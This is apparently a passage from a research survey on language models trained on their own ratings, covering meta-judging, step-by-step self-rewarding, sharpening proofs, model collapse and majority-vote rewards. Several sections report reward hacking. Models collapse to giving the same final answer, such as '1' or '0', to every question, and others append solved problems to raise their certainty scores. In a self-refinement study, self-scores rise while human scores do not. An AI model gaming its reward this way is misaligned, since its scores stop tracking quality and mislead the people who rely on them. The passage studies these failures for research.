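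The meta-judge quickly became unreliable. It preferred the judgment with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, it chose the one it read first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. The judge learned from these choices to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds and reported that the meta-judge's bias held back further improvement in the third. Chen and colleagues consider whether training a verifier on itself removes the circularity or only moves it to be the most important open question about such methods, and in this experiment much of the bias had moved to the meta-judge.

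Wu and colleagues found that after one round, a model trained on its own ratings did better than one trained on ratings from Starling-RM-34B, a larger reward model. The model trained on Starling's ratings scored 24.6% on AlpacaEval, slightly below its starting point and 3.2 points below the self-rated model. The researchers suspected that Starling tended to rate long answers higher.

### Mathematics, one step at a time

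Yuan and colleagues' model improved little at mathematics from training on its own ratings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, thought that a single rating for a long solution was too crude. To test this, they had GPT-4o judge mathematical reasoning in two ways. Its agreement with people was 0.32 when it rated whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step.

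In Zhang and colleagues' version, the model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution, compares them two at a time, and continues from the one that wins most often. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair, and the process repeats until the solution is complete. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models this way and ran plain self-rewarding for comparison. M1 is again trained only on seed data, so M4 has had three rounds of training on its own ratings. The table gives the average score on six sets of mathematics problems.

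| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, whole solutions | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7 billion weights, step by step | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72 billion weights, whole solutions | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72 billion weights, step by step | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

Under plain self-rewarding, the smaller model's average score barely changed for two rounds, and the larger model's ended below where it started. Both models did better with the step-by-step method. However, these averages give a set of 30 competition problems as much weight as one with thousands, so a few questions can move them. The larger model's drop from 58.5 to 55.8 under plain self-rewarding came from six questions, two on AIME 2024 and four on AMC 2023. Eight more right answers on those two competitions account for about four fifths of its gain under the step-by-step method.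 It gained about one point each on GSM8K and MATH, which are much larger sets. The smaller model's gain is more convincing because it includes 3.8 points on MATH.

Outside models contributed more than the self-rewarding rounds. OpenAI's o1 split nearly 29,000 solutions into steps and wrote the judgments that taught the models to compare them. This stage raised the smaller model's average from 36.1 to 51.3 and the larger one's from 48.6 to 55.9, while three rounds of step-by-step self-rewarding added four to five points to each. The models' accuracy as judges followed the same pattern. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 92.8% with o1's examples and was 92.2% three rounds later. Zhang and colleagues saw no plateau in the quality of the answers, but they lacked the resources to go past M4.

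### Ratings between near-equal answers

Preference training requires one answer to be labelled better even when two are about equally good, and that label is then mostly noise. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) reported in *CREAM* that gains in models of around 7 billion weights can shrink after several rounds, which they attributed to rating errors that build up across rounds. To correct for this, they also have the previous round's model rank the same answers. If the two versions of the model agree often enough, training uses the label unchanged. Otherwise it gives weight C to the pair as labelled and 1 − C to the reversed pair, where C measures how consistent the rankings are. At C = 0.9 the model learns almost the full preference, and at C = 0.5 it learns to treat the answers as equals. Their experiments went as far as M3.

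CREAM doesn't use written marks because the researchers considered small models too weak to produce good ones. Instead, the model rates an answer by how much more probable the answer has become than it was under a reference model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated rounds can make up for a poor start, but the proof also uses the model's own probabilities as the reward, so it doesn't cover loops with written marks. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) combines the two kinds of rating by training the model until its written ratings and its probabilities agree, then selecting pairs on which they do. As with repeated votes, a mistake shared by both versions of a model, or by both of its ways of rating, can still produce a confident label.

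The pairs also become less informative as the model improves. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran plain self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between the two scores shrank to a ninth of its original size. To keep the gap wide, the researchers used the original model's answers as the rejected ones when those were worse, and took better answers for the chosen side from a temporary copy trained one step ahead. Each round of this method required two training runs, so they compared two rounds of it with four of plain self-rewarding. Their method won 29.44% of AlpacaEval comparisons, versus 19.69% for plain self-rewarding.

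They also tested fine-tuning on only the model's highest-rated answers, the approach that had failed for Yuan and colleagues. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.7% before self-training to 9.0% and 9.6% in the first two rounds, then fell to 8.8% and 6.6% in the next two.

### Longer runs and where they stopped

Some models keep improving when trained on their own ratings, even though many of those ratings are wrong. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B learned to solve integrals by reinforcement learning, using its own ratings as the reward. It wrongly rejected about 10% of right answers and accepted about 10% of wrong ones. These rates barely changed during training, but the model kept getting better on problems it hadn't practised. Ratings with these error rates are very useful at the start of training. The model initially solved 54% of the problems, after allowing for answers in the wrong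 format, so about 91% of the answers it approved would have been right. Integrals may suit self-checking unusually well, because a model can check an answer by differentiating it.

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained only the judge, a model with 11 billion weights that assesses answers about images. The judge improved by about 10% on average in the first of four rounds and by about 3% in each later one. As it got better, the share of generated examples that the procedure kept rose from 19% to 43%, so later rounds improved the judge less despite having more data.

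*ImProver 2* (2026) repeated preference training on a model that rewrites formal mathematical proofs to make them shorter or more modular. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds. A measure of the proofs' dependencies peaked in the second round, and length and modularity peaked in the third. After that the scores levelled off or fell. The researchers suggest that the model had already absorbed the most common and useful ways to tidy a proof. This happened even though the loop filtered the model's output and scored it on measures such as length, which are more objective than the model's own opinion.

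*Learning through Discernment* (2026) followed a small model over many more updates. The model trained and took an exam every day for 14 days, and the runs differed only in what judged its practice. With the true reward as judge, it scored an average of 63.2 on the last day, compared with 14.2 without any training. When the model judged itself, it at first learned as fast as with the true reward and reached about 55 by day 7, but its average fell to 27.0 by day 14.

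Giving the model a user's reaction before it judged itself didn't prevent the decline. Those runs averaged 45 on day 7 and 23.1 on day 14. All nine self-judging runs that finished, with or without a user, ended below their own day-7 scores, and one fell to zero. Only four runs with the model as sole judge finished, and their final scores varied too much to show reliably that two weeks of self-judged training was better than none. If the experiment had stopped after a week, it would have shown a large gain. A six-day pilot rose and fell faster, going from 13 to 34 after one day and then down to 9.

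## Why the gains level off

Several of the loops described so far improved for a few rounds and then stalled or fell back. One explanation for both the rise and the stall is that a model that learns from its own ratings moves probability towards answers it already favours. Accuracy rises while this makes the model more consistent on questions it used to get right only some of the time, and stops rising when no such questions are left. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening and analyse when it works.

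### Finding the most likely answer

A program can easily compute the probability a model gives to a particular answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Finding the most probable answer is much harder, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Huang, Block and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They suggest that a model's hidden knowledge consists of its best answers, which it gives the highest probability but may seldom produce when sampled.

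Suppose a model begins its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it chooses evenly among four continuations, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 15%. After B it nearly always continues in the same way, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, starts with A and misses the most probable answer. If training squares the probability of every complete answer and rescales them to add up to 1, the most probable answer rises from 36% to 59%, and greedy decoding now finds it. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable answer once that answer has more than half of the probability.

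In this formal setting, a learner can only sample answers from the original model and see the probability of each sample. Sharpening succeeds if the new model gives the original model's most likely answer a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. A simple method is to sample N answers to each prompt, keep the most probable one, and fine-tune the model on the kept answers.

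This method fails on a prompt if the most likely answer never appears among the N samples. Ten samples miss an answer with a probability of 0.36 about 1% of the time, but fifty samples miss an answer with a probability of 0.001 about 95% of the time. The coverage coefficient measures this difficulty:

C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y\*)

Here π(y\*) is the probability the original model gives its most likely answer, so 1/π(y\*) is the average number of samples needed to draw that answer once. A few hard prompts can dominate the coefficient C. If the probability is 0.5 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, C is the average of 2 and 100, which is 51.

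Huang, Block and colleagues prove that this method needs a number of samples proportional to C/(δε²), apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the variety of models that training could produce. Halving the share of prompts on which sharpening fails therefore takes about four times as many samples. They also prove that, for a fixed δ, no method that draws the same number of samples for every prompt can do much better in the worst case. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores answers the model rarely samples can avoid the dependence on coverage, but their proof of this needs extra assumptions about the structure of the model.

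Good coverage is hard when answers are long. If an answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of 0.95, the whole answer appears about once in 28,500 samples. Huang, Block and colleagues therefore also analyse a looser goal, in which the model may converge on any answer nearly as probable as the best one.

These proofs do not require the most likely answer to be right. The researchers assume that it is a useful target, and in their tests, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. But picking the most probable of many samples lowered accuracy in some cases, either because the model was weak or because its most probable answers were short and left out the reasoning.

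### Squaring the probabilities

The proofs use the logarithm of an answer's probability as its reward, which is the simplest way for a model to rate itself. If p is an answer's old probability and β is the weight of reinforcement learning's penalty for straying from the starting model, the ideal new probability is proportional to

p × exp((log p)/β) = p^(1 + 1/β)

When β is 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Fu and colleagues studied a loop that repeats this update, using each new model's probabilities as the next round's reward. After two rounds the original probabilities have been raised to the fourth power, and after three they have been raised to the eighth.

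For example, a model takes a test with two problems. On the first, it gives the right answer 50% of the time, one wrong answer 30% of the time, and another 20%. On the second, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 40% of the time, and another 30%. The table shows how often it gives the right answer after each round.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
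| First problem (%) | 50 | 66 | 87 | 98 | 100 |
| Second problem (%) | 30 | 26 | 19 | 8 | 1 |
| Average (%) | 40 | 46 | 53 | 53 | 50 |

Average accuracy rises at first because accuracy on the first problem improves faster than accuracy on the second declines. It flattens when the first problem has little room left for improvement, then falls as the model loses its remaining right answers on the second. It settles at 50% because the original model's most likely answer was right on one of the two problems. With this reward, final accuracy always equals the share of problems on which the original model's most likely answer was right, which can be below the starting accuracy. For example, a model that gives the right answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer 55% of the time on every problem ends at 0% accuracy.

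Accuracy on a single problem can also rise before it falls. In each round, an answer gains probability if its probability is higher than the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. Suppose the right answer has 40%, one wrong answer has 42%, and 18 other wrong answers have 1% each. That sum is about 0.34, so both leading answers gain at first, while the other 18 lose probability. The right answer rises from 40% to 47%, then falls to 45%, 40% and 31% as the leading wrong answer overtakes it. Someone who stopped the experiment after one round would count this problem as a success. The self-judged model also learned well for a week before it declined, but sharpening may not be the cause, because that model learned from its own verdicts.

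When each answer is a single number or word, the loop ends up at the accuracy of a majority vote over a very large number of the original model's samples. Training lets the model reach that accuracy with a single sample, which saves computation but doesn't raise accuracy above the vote's. When answers include working, sharpening can do worse than a vote. Suppose five different solutions, each with a probability of 0.1, reach the right number, while one solution with a probability of 0.3 reaches a wrong number, and two more with 0.1 each reach other wrong numbers. A vote picks the right number, which has half of the probability. Sharpening by squaring each solution's probability and renormalizing lowers the right number's share from 50% to 31%, because that share is split among five solutions.

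### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Fu and colleagues first prove that a single round can fail if the starting model spreads its probability too thinly. Their finding that further rounds make up for a poor start rests on the following limit. After T rounds with n examples each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

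1/(γδ√n) × (1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2))

Here κ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model, and c is the smallest probability that any model in the run gives to its own top answer on any prompt. The margin γ is the smallest gap between the log probabilities of the top answer and the runner-up. Only the second term in the brackets depends on the starting model, and it shrinks with every round. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, each round divides it by about 3.3. Further rounds cannot remove the remaining error. Fu and colleagues point out that experiments with self-rewarding have found large early gains followed by a plateau.

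The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero throughout the run, and that the model is flexible enough to represent the ideal update. The first assumption is demanding for long answers. If c is 1 in 28,500, as in the 200-token example, and n is 10,000, the first term alone makes the limit 1.7/(γδ), which is more than 1 for any margin up to 1 and therefore uninformative.

More importantly, the guarantee concerns the model's confidence in its own top answer. In the two-problem example, the guarantee holds on both problems after four rounds, although the model is almost certain of a wrong answer on one. Fu and colleagues say the early rounds make the model consistent with itself before it learns anything more general. Their mathematics supports the claim about consistency, but shows that accuracy improves only if the answers the model initially favours are right.

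In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 15% of a set of human judgments, had it label the remaining answers, and retrained it on the labels it was confident about. They prove that accuracy never falls from round to round if the starting model is right more than half the time when it judges whether an answer is good or bad, and if its confident labels are right more than half the time in every round.

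A reward model with average accuracy above 50% can still make errors that the loop will never fix. Suppose a model is always right about 60% of the answers, always wrong about the other 40%, and equally confident about both. It meets both conditions, but training on its own labels only reinforces its existing judgments, so it stays at 60%. The argument also depends heavily on the second assumption, that the model's confidence remains a useful guide as training goes on, which is one of the things most likely to go wrong.

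In the experiments, the starting reward models were right 56% to 69% of the time. Retraining on their own labels raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points, to within about 0.3 points of models trained on all the human judgments. The first round added the most, 4.5 points on average. The second added the least, and one model got worse. Huang, Fan and colleagues then switched from pairs with one clearly good and one clearly bad answer to pairs of similar quality that the model had scored far apart, and accuracy rose again. A loop can therefore stall because it has used up its easy examples, before it reaches the limit of what the model can learn from its own labels. This loop was not closed, since it began with human judgments and used answers from existing datasets.

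### The information argument

A more general argument holds that no closed loop can keep improving, because it has no source of new information. The data processing inequality makes this precise. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Z comes from processing Y, with no other access to X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

After a model has generated, rated and trained on its own answers, its new weights cannot contain more information about any given fact in the world than its old weights did.

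The inequality limits what a closed loop can learn about the world, so a model cannot learn missing facts, such as old lottery numbers, by rating its own guesses. Accuracy can still improve, because a model may hold information that it rarely uses. In the two-problem example, average accuracy rose from 40% to 53% with no new information.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) uses a list to explain the difference between the information that data contains and the information a reader can use. (Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of predicting data by weighing every program that could have produced it, favouring shorter ones.) Suppose a list has 1,024 entries, exactly one of them a 1. The list fully determines the position of the 1, which is 10 bits of information. A reader who has time to inspect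 only half of the entries gains 5.5 bits on average, and one who inspects them all gains 10. The list is the same in both cases, but more computation makes more of its information usable.

In one experiment, extra computation improved predictions without extra data. Programs were given the first 16 digits of a string of 0s and 1s and had to predict the next 64. A method that averaged the predictions of every rule that fitted those digits was right 74.8% of the time when it could search the longest rules. A small neural network trained on the same 16 digits was right 54.4% of the time, little better than guessing.

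The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a model that lacks it needs computation more than information. A proof checker's verdict likewise follows from the proof and the fixed rules of logic, so the data processing inequality cannot explain why loops with a checker do better than closed ones. Zenil and colleagues point out that two methods can obey the same limit and still differ greatly in what they find with finite resources. The inequality therefore rules out unlimited growth in factual knowledge from a closed loop, but it doesn't predict that improvement in mathematics will stop after three rounds. Sharpening gives a more specific reason for the gains to level off, because the model runs out of problems on which the answer it rates highest is right and the answers it usually gives are wrong.

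### Model collapse and original data

Sharpening needs some kind of rating or selection. In a simpler loop, each new model learns from everything the previous one wrote. Zenil and colleagues start from the standard training loss, which is low when the new model gives high probability to the training text. If the old model's distribution is Q and the new model's is R, the average loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

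The first term, the entropy of Q, measures how spread out the old model's output is and does not depend on the new model. The second measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when the two are identical. The best new model is therefore an exact copy of the old one, and Zenil and colleagues conclude that "closed-loop distribution matching is not itself an improvement operator."

In practice, each generation trains on a finite sample, so it copies the previous one imperfectly. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ. If every generation consists of N answers drawn from the one before, that chance falls by an average of 1/N of its value each time. With ten answers, half the diversity is gone within seven generations, and with a thousand it takes about 700. Rare answers tend to disappear first, because an answer missing from one generation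 can never return. Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse.

Collapse and sharpening can both leave a model with a single answer to each question, but they differ in how that answer is selected. If collapse happens by chance alone, the probability that an answer survives equals its original share. In the two-problem example, the right answer would survive 50% of the time on the first problem and 30% on the second, so average accuracy would stay at 40%. Sharpening always keeps the model's most likely answer, which raises average accuracy to 50%.

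Ordinary engineering choices in self-training can unintentionally sharpen a model. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) traced the sharpening in its experiments to two common settings. One was top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, in this case just enough to reach 95% of the probability. If one token already has 96%, the sampler always picks it. The next model then learns to be more certain of that token, so the sampler discards the alternatives more often. The other setting, training on the same answers twice, accounted for most of the effect. The model's entropy stayed flat when it trained once on each answer and the sampler kept every token.

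The usual reply to model collapse is to keep some original data in the training mix. Zenil and colleagues model this with a fraction α of original data in each round:

Q(t+1) = αP + (1 − α)Q(t)

If a fraction α of the training data is original data, each round multiplies the distance between the model's distribution and the original distribution by 1 − α. With 10% original data in every round, about a tenth of the distance is left after 22 rounds. The model still returns to the original distribution if the fraction shrinks towards zero, as long as the fractions add up to infinity over all rounds. This holds for fractions of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial distance always remains. When each round uses a finite sample, the sample must also grow fast enough to keep random errors small.

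This agrees with the earlier studies that Zenil and colleagues review. In those studies, models that learned only from the previous generation's output could lose rare cases, and keeping the original data could prevent this. The simple model also shows why mixing in original data does not solve the levelling off. The original data pulls the language model back to P, where it would have been without self-training. This protects its range of answers but gives it no way to get better than its data.

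### A simulation with and without outside evidence

Zenil and colleagues used a simulation to compare a closed loop with two loops that received outside evidence. The simulation had 48 hidden rules, each of which produced a string of 0s and 1s. A program started with the first eight digits of a string and searched for a rule that fitted them. Over 14 rounds it collected more digits and revised its choice. In the closed loop, it predicted each new digit with its current rule and treated the prediction as evidence. In the other two loops, it learned the true value of a digit, either at a random position or at the position where the leading rules disagreed most.

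| | Closed loop | Random true digits | Chosen true digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the next 64 digits (%) | 53.8 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Hidden rule found (%) | 2.1 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Average rounds to find it | 14.7 | 7.3 | 5.0 |

The averages in the last row count 15 rounds for any rule the program didn't find. In all three loops, the program's rule agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so a researcher could not have identified the failing loop from that agreement alone.

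The result is a clear illustration, but the design almost guaranteed it. When a rule produces its own evidence, no digit can contradict it, so nothing caused the program to switch rules. The two successful loops received a true digit each round, not just a verdict on the program's guesses, so the comparison is between gathering data and gathering none. It doesn't show what would happen if an outside checker only accepted or rejected the program's proposals. The program searched a fixed set of 11,250 rules that included the right one, and the data had no errors.

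A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge that it uses unevenly in its usual answers, and its ratings may be better than its answers. This is the main reason self-rewarding might work, and the simulation leaves it out, because the simulated program started with eight digits and had no separate judgment. The formal result applies to a model that only imitates its own output. A model trained on the answers it rated highest is no longer trained to match its own distribution, so the proof that the best new model is a copy of the old one doesn't apply. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that any selection rule becomes part of the system and needs separate analysis. They argue, plausibly but without proof, that a self-made rule will end up measuring agreement instead of competence. They also tested 26 existing language models on predicting strings of digits, but did not train any of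 them on its own output.

They do not claim that an AI needs people in the loop to improve. A program that learns chess by self-play generates all its own games, but the rules of chess determine who wins. They also say that sustained, externally verified improvement by a system that only matched its own output would count against their thesis. Chen and colleagues survey the sceptical results on self-improvement more broadly and note that none of these results limits what a system can achieve when people direct it.

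Outside information seems to help a stalled loop only if it is relevant. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) had a model refine abstracts until its revisions had almost stopped changing them, then compared three kinds of outside feedback with continuing the loop as before. Feedback targeted at the particular abstract changed the text most, by 0.54 on the study's scale, compared with 0.43 for feedback that didn't match the abstract and 0.26 for general advice. Only the targeted feedback produced changes that improved the text, and these amounted to about 0.09.

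## How a model's own judgment fails under repeated training

A self-training loop that has levelled off can still get worse if training continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns whatever raises its reward, and a reward it generates itself only approximates what the researchers want, such as correct answers. Early in training, the reward and the quality of the answers usually rise together. Later, the model may find ways to raise the reward without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. How this happens depends on whether the reward comes from agreement among the model's samples, from its confidence, or from ratings it writes.

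### Agreement among samples

A majority vote among a model's answers can supply a training reward as well as a final answer. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without the answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and a program finds the most common one. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and the program uses 32 of them to update the weights. The updated model then writes the answers for the next vote, so the answer that counts as right can change during training.

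Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 MATH problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on one test also raised scores on the others, so the model did more than memorise its most common answers.

At the start, the vote picked the right answer to 11 of the 30 AIME problems, or about 37%. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gains to the accuracy of the rewards, 92% of which matched those an answer key would have given. Wrong attempts at a hard problem seldom agree with one another, so most of them earn 0 even when the vote picks a wrong answer.

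The 92% figure overstates how useful the reward is. Suppose 4 of 64 attempts are right, 10 share one wrong answer, and the other 50 are scattered among other wrong answers. The shared wrong answer wins the vote, yet 50 of the 64 rewards, or 78%, match those the answer key would give. Only the 10 attempts with the shared wrong answer are rewarded, so training on this question makes the model worse at it.

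*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and takes a larger share of the vote each round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Sharpening has the same end point. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or the program may have drawn too few samples to identify it. Drawing more samples helps only with the second.

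Zuo and colleagues found that a model can end up more accurate than the original model's vote, which would be impossible if it learned each question separately. On AMC, another American mathematics competition, the average attempt by a smaller Qwen model after training beat the untrained model's majority vote by more than 20 points. All the questions share one set of weights, so practice on one can improve the answers to others. Some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer properly. On the easiest of the five levels of MATH problems, the same model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Accuracy rose by only 16.8 points at the hardest level, where the untrained model had less relevant knowledge to build on.

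### One answer to every question

Sharing weights between questions also makes a worse failure possible. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward on larger sets of problems and tested the model on competition problems outside those sets. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. For comparison, they also trained the model on the true answers.

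| Training problems | Number | Outcome with the majority vote as reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | As good as true answers or better over ten passes |
| MATH | 12,000 | As good as true answers at first, then collapse after more than two passes |
| DAPO, mainly from a competition-training site | 17,398 | Peak after 400–600 steps, then collapse |

At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate on the test problems as before training, whichever set it had trained on. On DAPO, the hardest of the large sets, peak accuracy was about 75% of the accuracy eventually reached by training on true answers. One pass through DAPO takes nearly 1,100 steps, so the decline began before the model had seen every problem once.

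After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model replied to every problem with a few incoherent tokens and the final answer 1. All 32 attempts at a problem then agreed, so they all earned the full reward. The reward had jumped when accuracy began to fall, and so had the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the model's output had moved.

Sharpening alone doesn't explain this, because it pushes a model towards the answer it already gives most often to each question, and for mathematics problems that answer is rarely 1. The model had instead learned a rule that earned the reward on every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward depends only on agreement, so a model that ignores the question and always gives the same answer earns the maximum. They expect training to produce such a model whenever this rule is easier to learn than the mathematics.

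The shortcut raises a model's reward more on hard problems. If only 30% of its attempts match the winning answer, its average reward is 0.3, and a fixed answer would raise it to 1. If 90% match, a fixed answer adds only 0.1. This fits with the earlier collapse on DAPO. The researchers didn't establish how the shortcut starts, but when 32 attempts at a hard problem are widely scattered, three that end in the same small number may be enough to win the vote. Each such win makes that number slightly more likely on the next problem.

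Other experiments ended similarly. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared three methods that rely on self-generated rewards, and all three collapsed on both MATH and a set of about 14,000 DAPO problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science questions. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar in one, and derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel in the other. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both and earned the full reward. The vote counts only final answers, so training corrupted those before it damaged the reasoning.

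Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained only on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, and because accuracy stayed high, those answers must have differed from problem to problem. They suggest that a model can settle on a separate answer for each of 30 problems, after which it can learn nothing more from the reward. A large set keeps supplying new problems, and a rule that covers all of them earns more reward. This may be why Zuo and colleagues, who also trained on small test sets, reported steady gains.

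### Confidence as the reward

A vote works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoided this requirement with a method called Intuitor, which rewards the model's confidence. Their measure, self-certainty, is

average over the answer's tokens of KL(U‖p)

Here p is the model's probability distribution for the next token, and U gives every token the same probability. The score is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and rises as the probability concentrates on a few tokens. With a four-token vocabulary, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08. The model writes seven answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely, whether or not they are right.

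The table shows the percentage scores of Qwen2.5-3B before and after training on 7,500 MATH problems with different rewards. None of these runs trained on code.

| Test | Before | True answers | Majority vote | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH, 500 problems | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, writing code | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O, reasoning about code | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

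Training on the model's own confidence did slightly worse than training on true answers in mathematics and clearly better on code. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a reward that covers the whole text, not only the final answer. They also found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after this training than after training on true answers. That is good evidence for the method, because the score was still informative after the model had learned to raise it.

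In the same experiments, small changes to the setup made the reward fail. In one test, the starting model scored every answer throughout training, so the scorer no longer changed along with the model being trained. Around the hundredth update, the model being trained learned to append a second, already solved problem to each answer. This raised the average certainty, and accuracy collapsed as the answers grew longer. Training stayed stable when the scorer changed along with the model. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, went wrong from the start of training with the original settings, solving the given problem and then starting on an unrelated one. The researchers fixed this with a simpler prompt, smaller updates and 16 answers per question.

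Other measures of confidence did worse. The sharpening proofs use the logarithm of an answer's probability as the reward. When Zhao and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy dropped sharply and answers quickly became very short, because every extra token lowers the reward. Averaging the logarithm over the tokens led a smaller model to raise its reward by writing longer and longer answers. Rewarding low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token, led the smaller model to repeat one character whatever the prompt.

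The longest Intuitor runs that Zhao and colleagues describe made two passes through the 7,500 problems. Shafayat and colleagues' vote on MATH also looked sound for two passes, so it isn't clear that confidence would hold up longer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that if the model starts with too little knowledge of a subject, training can collapse at once or after a brief improvement.

Confidence can also be used to slightly adjust a reward based on the vote. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026), attempts that match the vote earn 1 and the others earn −1. A second score, based on how the model's uncertainty varies along the text, then adjusts the reward of the matching attempts by at most 0.05. With this adjustment, Qwen3-1.7B scored an average of 2.08 points higher on four tests than with the vote alone. Training lasted for two passes through 30 problems,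 which is too short to show whether the adjustment would prevent a collapse.

### Scores that rise without the writing improving

An essay has no final answer to vote on, but a model can still rate it. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) used one model as both writer and judge, with a different prompt for each role. The writer drafted and revised an essay, and the judge scored and commented on each version. People also scored the essays using the same criteria. Over successive revisions, the model's scores rose but the human scores did not.

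The people and the model used the same criteria, so their disagreement can't be explained by their looking for different things. The study didn't change the model's weights, so a loop can drift away from human judgment within a single conversation. This probably happens because the writer treats the judge's comments as instructions. It changes whatever the judge mentions, so faults the judge misses and habits it overrates survive every revision.

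Training on written ratings can make this drift permanent. This probably happened in the meta-rewarding experiments, where marks became inflated, and to the model that judged its own daily practice, which declined in the second week. The exploit is obvious when a model answers 1 to everything, but neither of these experiments shows exactly what its model learned to exploit.

### Higher scores from a narrower model

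Damage from repeated training can also go unnoticed. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, studied models that had improved on benchmarks through repeated preference training and similar methods. The models gave less varied answers than before and did worse on problems unlike those they had trained on. The researchers call this self-improvement reversal and argue that pass@1, the usual test, cannot detect it alone.

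A made-up test of 100 problems shows why. One model has an even chance of solving each problem, so its pass@1 is 50%, and in ten attempts it solves almost all of them at least once. Another model always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 60%. The second model is better for a user who asks once but worse for further self-training, because its attempts at a problem are either all right or all wrong, and the judge can't pick a correct one over an incorrect one.

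The evidence on unfamiliar problems is mixed. Wu and colleagues conclude that current self-improvement methods do not equip models for more complex problems, but Zuo and colleagues' models improved on tests they had not trained on, and Intuitor's training on mathematics helped with code. Those gains came from different training methods and shorter runs, so they show that the loss isn't inevitable, but not that it is rare.

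### Problems that a model writes for itself

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without human-written problems or answers. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that learns to solve them. It treats the Solver's majority answer to each problem as correct, and keeps only the problems on which between 30% and 80% of the Solver's attempts agree.

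The filter removes questions that are too easy to teach the Solver anything, but their labels are also the most likely to be right. Shafayat and colleagues found that agreement among a model's attempts correlates with correctness, so a question with 90% agreement is usually more likely to have a correct label than one with 40%. As the Challenger's problems get harder, the Solver's attempts agree less and the labels become less accurate, so a closed loop cannot escape a plateau simply by raising the difficulty.

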